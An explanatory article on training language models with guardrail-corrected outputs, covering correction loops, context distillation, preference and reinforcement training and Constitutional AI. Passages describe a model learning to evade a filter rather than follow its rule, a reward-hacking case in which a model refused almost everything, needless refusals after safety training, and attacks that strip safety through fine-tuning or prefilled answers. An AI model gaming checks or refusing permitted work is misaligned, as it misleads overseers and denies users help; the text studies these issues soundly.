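# Training AI Models on Outputs Corrected by Runtime Guardrails

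## What runtime corrections are and how they become training data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from very large amounts of text. Many companies that offer these models to the public also run guardrails, which are systems outside the model that check its inputs or outputs while it runs and can block, replace or rewrite them. When a guardrail flags a problem with an output, the surrounding software replaces the output, has the model generate another, or revises it before anyone uses it. This cycle is a correction loop, and the answer it produces is the corrected output.

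A guardrail takes time and computing power to run, and it leaves the model unchanged, so the model can make the same mistake again. Developers can instead collect the corrected outputs and train the model on them, hoping it will behave well without the guardrail. Researchers disagree about whether they should. Much depends on whether such training teaches the model the rule behind the correction or only how to satisfy the filter.

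### One answer, four corrections

A user asks what year a group formed, identifying the group only by its 1991 live album, which includes the anti-war song "Highwire". The model also receives a short text that identifies the group as the Rolling Stones, who formed in London in 1962, but it answers 1988. *Bridging the Safety Gap* (Han, Avestimehr and He, 2025) uses this example as training data for a guardrail pipeline called Wildflare GuardRail. Software that catches the error can handle it in several ways.

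A guardrail can block the answer and send a fixed message instead, such as an apology for not being able to help. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) describes this mathematically. If the guard model assigns probability *g* to the verdict "safe" for a given question and answer, the user receives the original answer with probability *g* and the fixed refusal with probability 1 − *g*. The model and guard together therefore behave like one larger model with its own probabilities for each reply, and a training procedure can try to copy that larger model. Blocking is common in practice. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a version for its model Claude, in which a probe that uses little compute screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activity and passes suspicious exchanges to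 a stronger classifier. The system adds roughly 1% to computing costs.

The software can also resample, which means discarding the answer and running the same question again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so another attempt may produce 1962. The model gets no information about what was wrong, and the software needs a limit on the number of attempts.

Wildflare GuardRail uses the longer method of critique and rewriting. A small detector model receives the question, the background text and the answer, and generates either "No" or "Yes" with an explanation of the error. The software treats the answer as faulty if the detector gave "Yes" at least as high a probability as "No" for its opening word. A repair model then receives all of this material, including the explanation, and writes a new answer. Given the explanation that the Rolling Stones formed in 1962, not 1988,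 it answers 1962. In tests by Han and colleagues, the detector was right 78% of the time and the repair model fixed 80.7% of the made-up answers it received, so some errors go undetected and others remain after repair.

The remaining option is to steer the model with a hidden prompt, an instruction that the user does not see. Here, the prompt might tell the model to give only dates that appear in the supplied text. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the company can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, if a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware.

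Real systems mix these methods. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) holds back the latest 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the user while a guard model checks the text. If the guard flags it, the software deletes the held-back tokens and prompts the model to criticise what it wrote, starting with a phrase like "oh I'm sorry, I just realized". That self-criticism becomes part of the answer and steers what the model writes next. This repeats until the guard passes the text or the software has tried five times. The user never sees the deleted words, but the apology stays in the corrected output, and a model trained on such outputs could learn to produce it too.

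The choice of loop affects the quality of the corrected answers. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) scored 4,276 answers from four commercial models on eight qualities, including safety, fairness and transparency. They put the 426 answers that fell below the pass mark through three different loops. Transparency, accountability and inclusivity scored badly in more than 80% of all answers, whichever model wrote them, so the paper also counts passes on the other five qualities alone. A separate judge model rated each answer's usefulness, which averaged 4.70 out of 5 before correction.

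| Loop | Passed, all eight qualities | Passed, five qualities | Usefulness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Rewrite by a second, safety-tuned model | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |
| Rewrite by the original model, using the feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |

The 96.9% pass rate measures agreement with the guardrail, because the same evaluator supplied the feedback for the rewrites and decided whether they passed. The independent rating of usefulness fell by 22.3%. A developer who chose training data by pass rate alone would pick the loop with the least useful answers.

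### Four routes into training

A model's weights are the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into text. For any prompt, they define a distribution, meaning a probability for every possible answer. A runtime correction changes one answer without changing the weights, whereas training changes the weights and therefore the whole distribution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) groups the training that follows a model's initial learning into supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Corrections can be used as training data in any of the three.

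Robotics has long had a version of the problem. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) explains that many language-model guardrails act on a finished response, while a robot's "shield" intercepts an unsafe movement before the robot makes it. The robot's learning algorithm then has two actions on record, the one it proposed and the one the shield allowed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the part of the system that estimates the value of actions on the action the robot carried out, and not only on the unsafe proposal. Language-model developers face the same question about the first attempt and the corrected output, and have answered it in several ways.

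Supervised fine-tuning uses only the corrected output, which becomes the target answer. It adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more probable given the prompt. For the "Highwire" question, the target is 1962, and both the wrong answer and the explanation of the error are left out of the data. If a larger or better-instructed system produced the target, the method is a form of distillation. In context distillation, a hidden prompt helps produce the target, and the developer then trains the model without that prompt. Self-critique training uses answers that a model has revised against written principles.

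Preference training also keeps the first attempt. Each example contains a preferred answer (1962) and a rejected one (1988), and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Li, Zhang and colleagues did this for a small model at the Chinese video company Bilibili (*Index SLM Technical Report*, 2026). For unsafe requests, the rejected answer was the model's ordinary reply, and the preferred answer was a refusal the same model had written under a special system prompt. They had also tried refusals written by people, but those were so unlike the model's own text that training on them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities.

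The two methods can also be used in sequence. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on answers from a safer model, then using preference training to make it favor those answers over the original model's. Fine-tuning alone produced fluent text but only limited safety gains, while preference training alone improved safety but made the writing worse. Using both produced text that was fluent and safe.

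A developer can also filter the data instead of rewriting it. The developer runs the guardrail over a collection of answers, removes the ones it flags, and trains the model on the rest. The guardrail then affects the model only by excluding flagged answers, such as 1988, from the training data.

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) combined filtering with a hidden prompt. When a request was harmful, they told a model so and instructed it to refuse, then kept the replies that a guard model accepted. They added accepted answers to harmless requests and fine-tuned the model on the whole set. The replies included the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer. On a test of harmful requests, the share of harmful responses from the smallest model in the study fell from 68.4% to 40.4%, while its average score on reasoning tests fell from 45.0% to 44.0%.

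Reinforcement learning doesn't need a target answer. The model generates answers, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A guardrail acts as a penalty by lowering the reward when it fires. Guardrails can also influence training indirectly. Anthropic says that when its checks flag harmful outputs, one possible response is to update the reward models, which score answers during training.

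*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, offers a rare comparison of runtime correction and training, because the team used one family of guard models for both. In the detect-and-retry loop of Hu and colleagues, the guard raised a small Qwen model's share of safe answers from 47.5% to 85.7% without changing the model's weights. The team then trained the same model with a reward of one point if the guard judged both the chain of thought and the answer safe, and zero otherwise. Safety reached 99.7%, but the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The model had learned to score well by refusing, a case of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A mixed reward that also penalised refusals and rewarded helpfulness brought refusals down to 5.3%, with safety at 86.5%, about the same as with the runtime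 loop but without needing it.

Whichever route a developer takes, it matters where the training answers come from. On-policy data are answers the model being trained generates in its current state. Off-policy data come from a person, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. Reinforcement learning mostly uses on-policy data, while rewrites by a second model are off-policy. The answers Lee and colleagues used lie in between, because a frozen copy of the original model wrote them all before fine-tuning began.

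Researchers often measure how far training data depart from a model's own habits with KL divergence, a number that expresses how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and grows as one of them favours answers that the other makes rare. Lee and colleagues use it to show what a filter costs. Let *p* be the model's original distribution, α the share of its answers that the guard accepts, and *p*⁺ the distribution of those accepted answers. For any training target *r* that consists only of accepted answers,

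KL(*r* ‖ *p*) = −log α + KL(*r* ‖ *p*⁺).

The first term is the minimum needed to satisfy the filter. It is about 0.1 if the guard accepts 90% of the model's answers, and about 3 if it accepts 5%. The second term is zero only when the target matches the distribution of the model's own accepted answers, which resampling produces if it has no limit on attempts. Rewrites by another model usually increase the second term. A hidden prompt can also increase it, although it makes acceptable answers easier to obtain.

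A small divergence means that training changes the model little, but it doesn't show that the accepted answers are good. Every guardrail consistently misses some kinds of bad output, and those outputs count as accepted. Filtering makes them slightly more common, because the probability that belonged to the flagged answers now goes to everything that passed.

### Rules, filters and how to tell them apart

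People who worry about such training often ask whether it gives a model "genuine values" or teaches it "filter evasion". Both phrases can describe behaviour without any claim about the model's inner life. A model has genuine values in this sense if it follows the rule behind the corrections, including in cases that no guardrail ever scored. It has learned filter evasion if it behaves well only where the guardrail would catch a fault. A model can be somewhere in between, or differ from one subject to another.

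For the "Highwire" question, the rule might be to state only what the supplied text supports. Suppose a developer has trained one model that learned this rule and another that learned to get past the detector. Both answer 1962 to the original question, and the training score doesn't show which model learned the rule, but four changes of circumstance can.

If the guardrail and any sign of it in the prompt are removed, a model that learned the rule still gives supported dates, but a model whose good behaviour depended on those signs goes back to giving unsupported ones.

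A held-out monitor, one that played no part in training, should find few errors in the first model's answers. In the second model's answers, it should find the errors that the original detector misses, perhaps invented details of a kind the detector was never good at catching. To avoid what it calls "metric hack", the Qwen team did not use its own guard to grade the models trained with that guard. The safety scores still depended on which outside monitor was used. The model trained on the mixed reward scored 86.5% with a large Qwen model as judge and 98.1% with a classifier called WildGuard.

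The rule still applies when the situation is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, such as a clause in a contract instead of a fact about a rock band. But there is no reason to expect a habit fitted to the detector's reactions to music trivia to carry over.

One test is to ask each model to explain its answer. The model that learned the rule should be able to identify the supporting sentence and correctly predict what it would do if that sentence were missing. The other model may give an explanation that doesn't match its behaviour. This is the easiest test to fool, because training can make explanations sound right without changing anything else. An explanation counts as evidence only if the stated reason predicts the model's behaviour in further cases.

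A model may also do badly on contracts for reasons other than evasion, such as having too few examples or being unable to follow legal language. Selective failure, in which errors are concentrated where the training guardrail could not detect them, is stronger evidence of evasion.

Whether to train on corrections is a separate question from whether to run guardrails at all, since a developer can train on corrections and still keep the guardrail on. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that if a model's safety is only in its weights, nothing outside the model can stop a harmful action when it fails. There are three main positions on training. Some hold that developers should train the corrections into the weights, so that the model behaves well even where no guardrail is running. Others would train on corrected answers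 only together with the critiques and reasons behind them, because an answer alone does not show which rule it follows. Others would keep the guardrail's signal out of training, so that the model never learns to satisfy the check people rely on to catch its faults.

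## The case for building corrections into the weights

A runtime guardrail corrects the same fault every time it appears, using computing power and delaying the output each time, whereas training the correction into the model needs to happen only once. Supporters of building corrections into the weights add that the model then keeps the good behaviour wherever it runs, including on computers without a guardrail.

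### What a separate guardrail costs

Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook's AI research group made an early version of this argument in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020). They pointed out that a developer who openly releases a model with a separate safety classifier must share two systems, and that users need enough memory to load both. Anyone who downloads the model can also leave the classifier out. Their more ambitious reason was that, in the long term, a chatbot should itself recognise when what it is saying is unsafe.

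A large provider may hardly notice the running costs of guardrails, since Anthropic's screening of Claude adds only about 1% to computing costs, but a second model may not fit on a phone. Hidden prompts require extra computation in every conversation and take up space in the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a 4,600-word prompt with models whose window held 8,192 tokens, which left about 1,500 tokens for everything else.

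Context windows have grown since then, but long prompts still use memory. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) found in *Doc-to-LoRA* that a 128,000-token text added more than 12 gigabytes to a small model's memory use. Converting the text into a small set of extra weights cut this to under 50 megabytes. They call safety prompts prime candidates for this because they must stay in the window for as long as the model is in service. Most safety prompts are far shorter, though, so the saving would usually be smaller.

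The argument about openly released models is stronger, but it has limits, because safety built into the weights is harder to remove but not permanent. Deleting a classifier takes no skill, while changing a model's weights takes a little data and computing time. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on harmful answers, which reduced its share of safe responses on a standard test from 90.2% to 3.3%. The damage can also be accidental. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary mathematics problems, and its rate of harmful responses on one test rose from 10.5% to 22.9%.

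A guardrail also doesn't change how often the model itself produces bad answers. Suppose a model answers 10% of difficult requests badly and the guardrail misses one in five of those answers. Users then receive a bad answer to 2% of difficult requests. If training halves the model's own rate, that figure drops to 1%, provided that the guardrail still misses only one in five. It may miss a larger share if the same guardrail selected the training data, because the remaining faults are likely to be the ones it can't detect.

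### Replacing bad replies before training

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. It had been trained on 1.5 billion examples of conversation from Reddit, and then on a smaller set of friendlier conversations written by paid workers.

The team kept abusive messages in the training data and changed the replies. A classifier checked each training example, and if it flagged either the latest message or the reply to it, a program replaced the reply with a canned change of subject. Removing the offensive examples was the more obvious first step, but a model trained without abusive messages would not learn how to respond to them. Chatbots of the time also often copied the user's wording, so such a model might repeat an insult.

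In one example, a Reddit user asks whether it is acceptable to hate everyone, and another answers, "I accept that I hate you too." The altered data replaces that answer with an offer to talk about Party City, a chain of party shops. The program picked the new subject at random from 1,087 safe topics. The team then trained the chatbot in the usual way, and the finished version ran without the classifier. In effect, the team had distilled into the chatbot a guardrail that blocks a reply and sends a fixed message instead.

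The developers could choose how much training relied on the altered examples. To see the effect, they had each version of the chatbot continue 2,000 Reddit conversations and used a simple classifier to check the replies.

| Weight on altered examples | Replies flagged as unsafe | Replies that changed the subject |
|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 10.0% | – |
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 29.3% |
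| 1.0 | 2.1% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 66.1% |

Most of the improvement came with a steep rise in evasion. When the team trained a chatbot from scratch on altered Reddit data, instead of fine-tuning the existing one, the classifier flagged only 0.1% of replies, but 97.2% of all replies changed the subject. In a related experiment with smaller models, removing every Reddit example with an unsafe message or reply had cut the training data by 30%, so a chatbot that changes the subject 66.1% of the time seems to have learned to do so in many more cases than the classifier would flag.

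These figures apply to Reddit, where the same simple classifier flagged 16.5% of replies written by people. In normal conversations with people, the trained versions changed the subject in fewer than 1% of replies. Raters who compared conversations showed no significant preference between the original chatbot and the versions that changed the subject. A version trained to give a canned apology was less popular with them, so the team preferred changing the subject.

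The hardest test used 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots into saying something offensive. Three people judged each reply.

| System | Replies judged acceptable |
|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 55.0% |
| Trained from scratch on altered data | 68.3% |
| Fine-tuned on altered data | 75.6% |
| Fine-tuned on data altered by a second classifier | 78.3% |
| Original chatbot with the first classifier running | 87.2% |
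| Original chatbot with a classifier trained on attacks | 94.4% |

Fine-tuning produced a little under two thirds of the improvement that came from running the same classifier alongside the chatbot. The version trained from scratch looked almost perfect in the automatic check, but people rated it the worst of the trained versions, so relying on that check would have led the team to pick the wrong model.

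The 94.4% isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the team never used its best classifier to alter training data. The team had trained that classifier on about 5,000 conversations in which people attacked chatbots. The result does show that a separate guardrail has a practical advantage, because developers can improve and redeploy it without retraining the chatbot. This guardrail changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies in ordinary chat.

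Xu and colleagues concluded that the training method still lagged behind the external classifier. Later methods have come closer. In the Qwen team's experiment, reinforcement learning with a mixed reward produced about as many safe answers as the runtime loop. Finding better replacement answers is another way to improve on the early results, since a canned change of subject teaches a model very little about what a good reply would have been.

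### Training a prompt into the weights

A model can often write a better answer if it has better instructions, and context distillation takes advantage of this. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method with a prompt of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They wanted a model that behaved as if it had the prompt even when they didn't supply it.

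Let *p*₀ be the original model, *C* the prompt and *X* the text that follows. With the prompt in place, the model gives each possible continuation the probability *p*₀(*X* | *C*). The new model, *p*θ, starts from existing weights and must learn to give the same probabilities when *C* is absent. Training therefore minimises

L(θ) = KL(*p*₀(*X* | *C*) ‖ *p*θ(*X*)).

Writing out the divergence gives two sums over the possible continuations:

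L(θ) = Σ *p*₀(*X* | *C*) log *p*₀(*X* | *C*) − Σ *p*₀(*X* | *C*) log *p*θ(*X*).

The first sum doesn't involve the new model, so training can only affect the second. The second sum resembles the loss in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that it weights every continuation by the probability the prompted model gave it, instead of treating one continuation as correct. The full loss reaches zero only when the new model's probabilities match the prompted model's.

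The team placed the prompt in front of ordinary text and of questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and had its largest model, with 52 billion parameters, predict each next token. At every position, the team saved the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens and the combined probability of all the others. It then trained models of several sizes to reproduce those probabilities without the prompt.

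Fine-tuning the model on the prompt itself has two problems. A single prompt is a tiny dataset, so the model may memorise it and lose other abilities. Fine-tuning also makes the model more likely to produce text like the prompt, rather than teaching it what should come after the prompt, as distillation does.

Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference between context distillation and fine-tuning on a prompt with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model given the list as a prompt predicts 64 next, and context distillation would train another model to predict 64 without seeing the list. A model fine-tuned on the list does not predict 64 at the start, although it will continue the count once someone starts it. Similarly, fine-tuning a model on the safety instruction "Refuse to help people build weapons" makes it more likely to write that sentence, while distilling the instruction makes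 it more likely to refuse.

In the larger models, distillation reduced toxic text about as much as the prompt did. The prompt also made the models better at choosing harmless answers, even though none of its fourteen conversations showed an assistant refusing a dangerous request. This is an encouraging sign that models can learn more than the examples show them. Human raters still preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, and distillation's benefit over plain fine-tuning shrank when the models also received a short prompt.

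*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) turned this into a more general method. The teacher and student start as the same model, but the teacher receives detailed instructions and may write out its reasoning before answering. A program extracts the teacher's final answer, and the student learns to give that answer after a much shorter prompt. A correction loop can serve as the teacher in the same way, with its instructions, drafts and revisions discarded before training.

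One experiment tested an 11-billion-parameter model on ten language tasks, scoring how closely its answers matched reference answers. The model scored 43.4 with full instructions and 9.0 without them. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without instructions, keeping about three quarters of their benefit while using 11 times fewer tokens.

Safety rules change, and editing a prompt is much easier than retraining a model. Snell and colleagues therefore checked whether a second round of distillation could overwrite the first. They taught a model to perform one of four tasks depending on the number it was given, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. At first, each number appeared only with inputs from its own task. The model then scored 68% when given the right number but also 61% when given the wrong one, because it could identify the task from the input alone. When every number appeared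 with every kind of input, the scores were 70% and 16%. A developer updating a safety rule would probably also need training examples that the model can't get right by relying on some other clue.

Meta used context distillation for safety in Llama 2, a family of openly released models. As Touvron and colleagues explain in *Llama 2* (2023), the developers placed a safety instruction before hostile prompts, collected the model's answers, and fine-tuned the model to give those answers without the instruction. Doing the same with ordinary requests made the model less helpful and led it to refuse more harmless ones, so they limited the method to hostile prompts. Even there, some good answers became vague and full of generic warnings. The developers then had a reward model score both versions and kept the new answer only if it scored higher.

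The Llama 2 case suggests a general reason why distillation can cause needless refusals. At runtime, a classifier can decide when to add a safety instruction, and most conversations never receive it. After distillation, the model must judge from the request alone whether to be cautious, and it can learn to do so only if the training data include harmless requests with helpful answers.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

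These early forms of context distillation train the student on text it did not write. In use, however, a model builds each answer on the words it has already produced, so a bad start may lead to a partial answer unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The formula from Askell and colleagues is a forward divergence, which weights each difference by the teacher's probabilities. It heavily penalises a student for rarely giving an answer the teacher often gives, but penalises it less for giving answers the teacher almost never would. A reverse divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), weights differences by the student's probabilities instead, so it heavily penalises a student that often does something the teacher avoids.

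Suppose a prompted teacher receives a dangerous request. It plainly refuses 49.95% of the time, offers safer help 49.95% of the time and complies 0.1% of the time. One student gives each safe reply 40% of the time and complies 20% of the time. Another refuses 98% of the time, offers safer help 1.9% of the time and complies 0.1% of the time. The first student is closer to the teacher under forward divergence (0.22 versus 1.30), even though it often complies. The second is closer under reverse divergence (0.60 versus 0.88). It is the safer student, but it rarely offers help.

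Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, combined the reverse divergence with on-policy data. The student answers a request *x* without the prompt *c*. The teacher then reads the prompt, the request and the student's answer *y*, and works out what probabilities it would have given each next token. The training loss averages the differences over the answer:

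L(θ) = E[ (1/|*y*|) Σₜ KL( *p*θ(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ‖ *p*_teacher(· | *c*, *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ) ].

E is the average over answers the student generates, |*y*| is the length of the answer in tokens, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the answer before token *t*. If the student begins to comply with a dangerous request, it gets feedback on that sentence, which a fixed set of good answers would never contain, and on how to continue from it.

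The Microsoft Research team tested this with a prompt for identifying hateful posts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model classified 70.7% of posts correctly without the prompt and 75.3% with it. Ordinary context distillation raised its accuracy to 77.2%, and the on-policy version raised it to 79.6%. A smaller Llama model reached about 83% with either method.

The on-policy version also did less damage to other skills. When the same prompt was distilled into a small Qwen model, the on-policy version left its accuracy on medical questions close to where it had started and about 4 percentage points higher than ordinary distillation did. However, the teacher had to stay fixed. In a separate test with a medical prompt, accuracy was 56.8% with a fixed teacher but 50.0% when the teacher changed along with the student.

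*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to declining harmful requests, which is a different skill from labelling hateful posts. "Safety tax" is an established term for the reasoning ability that models often lose in safety training. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model, prompted to refuse if the request is harmful and to answer helpfully if it isn't. The student is given neither prompt. Training uses an equal mix of forward and reverse divergence.

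The choice of safety prompt mattered a great deal, because a student can learn little from a teacher that behaves the same way. The team wrote 30 candidate prompts and measured how often each one changed the frozen model's answer from unsafe to safe. It then trained three models with three prompts whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, the prompts that had changed more answers before training led to fewer harmful answers after it.

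The prompted and unprompted models disagreed most in the first ten tokens of an answer, particularly at words such as "Sure" and "Here" that often begin a compliant reply. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, so long stretches of text that have little to do with safety also change the model. On-policy distillation makes almost no update at tokens where the teacher and student already agree.

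The study compared on-policy distillation with two forms of fine-tuning on fixed answers, using five reasoning models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. One of the fine-tuning methods was ThinkSafe, by Lee and colleagues, in which the model writes its own answers and a guard model filters them. The averages across the five models are as follows.

| Training | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Reasoning score |
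|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| Fixed answers from a larger model | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| Fixed answers from the model itself | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

On-policy distillation nearly eliminated the average loss of reasoning ability, but needless refusals were still about ten times as common as before training. Results varied between models. One Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters refused 0.2% of harmless requests before training and 11.9% after on-policy distillation, compared with 4.6% after training on its own fixed answers. The smallest model lost 3.7 points on reasoning, while the largest Qwen model gained 2.5.

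Fu and colleagues then attacked the trained models. In one attack, they wrote the opening words of a compliant answer and had the model continue. This worked 37.3% of the time on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model before safety training and never after on-policy distillation, which had changed the opening of the answer most. Against an automated attacker that kept rewriting its request in response to the model's answers, on-policy distillation did worse than training on fixed answers on three of the five models, though all five were safer than before training.

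### Training on the guardrail's verdicts

In the distillation methods above, the model learns mainly from a prompt. A guardrail's verdicts can also guide training directly, and two recent methods use them to prevent a model from becoming less safe when someone fine-tunes it for a new task.

Fang and colleagues mix safety examples into the new task's training data. Developers rarely publish the safety data they used originally, so the model produces a substitute by writing safety-related requests and answering them. A guardrail flags the unsafe answers, and a revision step replaces them with safe ones. Fewer than 10% of the answers need revising, but the team tries to make revised answers half of the safety examples. Safety examples make up one tenth of the training data.

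Revising the flagged answers worked far better than discarding them. The team fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on five tasks and averaged its rate of harmful responses. The rate was 6.3% with no safety examples, 5.0% when the safety set left out the flagged answers, and 0.6% when the set included revised versions of them.

The formula for how far filtering shifts a model's distribution helps explain the difference. If the guardrail accepts more than 90% of the model's answers, removing the rest shifts the distribution by a divergence of at most about 0.1, so the model mostly trains on what it would have said anyway. Revised answers add something new because they give the model good responses to the requests it handled badly.

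The loss of ability varied by model. Llama's accuracy on all five new tasks stayed within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. A Mistral model's harmful responses fell from 45.5% to 13.7%, but it lost 9.3 points on a test of working out what pronouns refer to and 4.2 points on medical questions. Adding more safety data did not always help. When its share rose from 10% to 30% during mathematics training, the Llama model's harmful responses on one test increased from 0.9% to 8.1%.

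A low rate of harmful responses doesn't rule out needless refusals, because a model that refuses everything also scores well, as the Qwen team found with its first reward. Accuracy on mathematics or medical questions is only a partial check, since few of those questions sound dangerous enough to trigger a refusal.

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* uses a guardrail in a more detailed way. Whole-answer filtering accepts or rejects each training example in full, but a single answer can begin with a sensible warning and go on to give dangerous instructions. The method, called dynamic safety shaping, divides the answer into short chunks and has the guardrail check it again after each one. If *s* is the probability that the guardrail gives to "safe" at the end of a chunk, the loss for each token in that chunk is

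*s* × (ordinary fine-tuning loss) + (1 − *s*) × λ × KL(*p*θ ‖ *p*_original),

where *p*θ is the model in training, *p*_original is the safe model it started from, and λ sets the strength of the second part. When the text looks safe, *s* is close to 1 and the model learns from it normally. When it looks unsafe, *s* is close to 0, and the loss instead keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

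In one extreme case, every training example was harmful. A small Llama model fine-tuned on this data without protection gave safe responses to 3.3% of requests on one test. Filtering whole answers raised that to 79.2%, and dynamic safety shaping raised it to 89.4%. GPT-4o rated the responses, so the measured improvement does not depend on ratings from the guardrail used in training. All three versions of the model scored about 47% on a broad knowledge test.

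In a milder case, nine parts of the data were mathematics problems, one part was harmful and one part was known to be safe. Dynamic safety shaping again produced the safer model, with a safety score of 97.5% against 94.2% for filtering. Its mathematics score was slightly lower, at 35.1% against 35.6%.

The method also coped better with a weaker guardrail. When the researchers replaced a guardrail that missed 3% of harmful training examples with one that missed 18%, safety fell by 22.9 percentage points under whole-answer filtering but by only 3.8 under dynamic safety shaping. They derive an upper limit on how harmful the fine-tuned model can become:

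Harm(new model) ≤ Harm(original model) + √(2ε) + δ.

Harm is the probability of a harmful response, ε is the average KL divergence between the new model and the original, and δ is the guardrail's worst-case rate of missing harmful text. A developer can reduce ε by keeping the new model closer to the original, though this may slow its progress on the new task. Further training does not reduce δ, which depends on the guardrail and how often it checks the answer.

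## The case for training on critiques and reasons as well as corrected answers

The methods described so far train a model on good answers or on a guardrail's scores, without an explanation of what was wrong with the original answer. Some researchers and AI companies want training to include that explanation, because several rules could have produced the same corrected answer.

Suppose a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the corrected answer declines. A model trained on this example might learn not to help people invade others' privacy, or it might equally learn to refuse any request that contains the words "hack" and "wifi". If someone who has forgotten their password asks how to hack into their own wifi, only a model that learned the first lesson would help.

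A developer can teach a model a rule by adding examples until no other rule fits them all, or by including the rule itself in the training data. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues for including the rule, because models that see only labelled examples have to infer it. This takes more data and makes them worse at telling acceptable requests from unacceptable ones.

### How Constitutional AI writes its corrections

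Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, the best-known way to produce corrections from written principles. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers. People still wrote the principles, called a constitution, and judged which answers were helpful.

The process starts with a model that has learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. In the paper's example, someone asks this model for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommends an app called VeryEasyHack, which doesn't exist. The software then randomly draws one of 16 principles, each made up of an instruction to criticise the answer and an instruction to rewrite it. Here the first instruction is to identify how the answer is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The model replies that hacking into someone's wifi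 invades their privacy and may be against the law. It then follows the second instruction and rewrites its answer to call the plan an invasion of privacy, advise against it and warn of legal trouble.

The new answer then replaces the old one, the software draws another principle, and the cycle repeats until there are four revisions. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the team added worked examples of both to the prompt.

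The team ran this loop on 182,831 hostile prompts. People had written 42,496 of them, and a language model had written the rest. The team then took a fresh model, trained only to predict text, and fine-tuned it on the revised answers. According to the paper's detailed account, these included the revisions from every round, although its overview mentions only the final revision of each answer. To keep the model useful, the team also trained it on ordinary helpful answers to more than 135,000 harmless prompts.

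In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to a hostile prompt. A feedback model compares them using a principle, such as an instruction to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The software then rescales the probabilities the feedback model assigns to the two choices so that they add up to one. For example, probabilities of 0.2 for answer A and 0.6 for answer B become a label of 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B.

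These labels train a preference model, whose scores serve as the reward. In the usual design, if the label for the better answer is *q*, training pushes the gap between the two scores towards

log( *q* / (1 − *q*) ).

A label of 0.75 therefore produces a gap of about 1.1. The team also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before it chose, which made it better at recognising harm but also pushed its labels close to 0 or 1. A label of 0.98 produces a gap of 3.9, and models trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. The team eventually limited these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which keeps the gap below about 0.4. The written reasoning could still determine which answer was preferred, but it had almost no effect on how strongly.

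### Results of the original experiments

Paid workers compared the models by chatting with two at once and picking the better answer to each message. The team converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The largest models had 52 billion parameters.

The model that had gone through both stages was the most harmless, followed by a model trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harm, then the model fine-tuned on revised answers alone, and finally the original model, which had been trained only to be helpful. Fine-tuning on revised answers alone also produced a less helpful model than either kind of training on human judgements. The corrected outputs therefore improved the model less than the rankings that followed them. Bai and colleagues expected this, since they meant the fine-tuning mainly to give reinforcement learning a better starting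 point.

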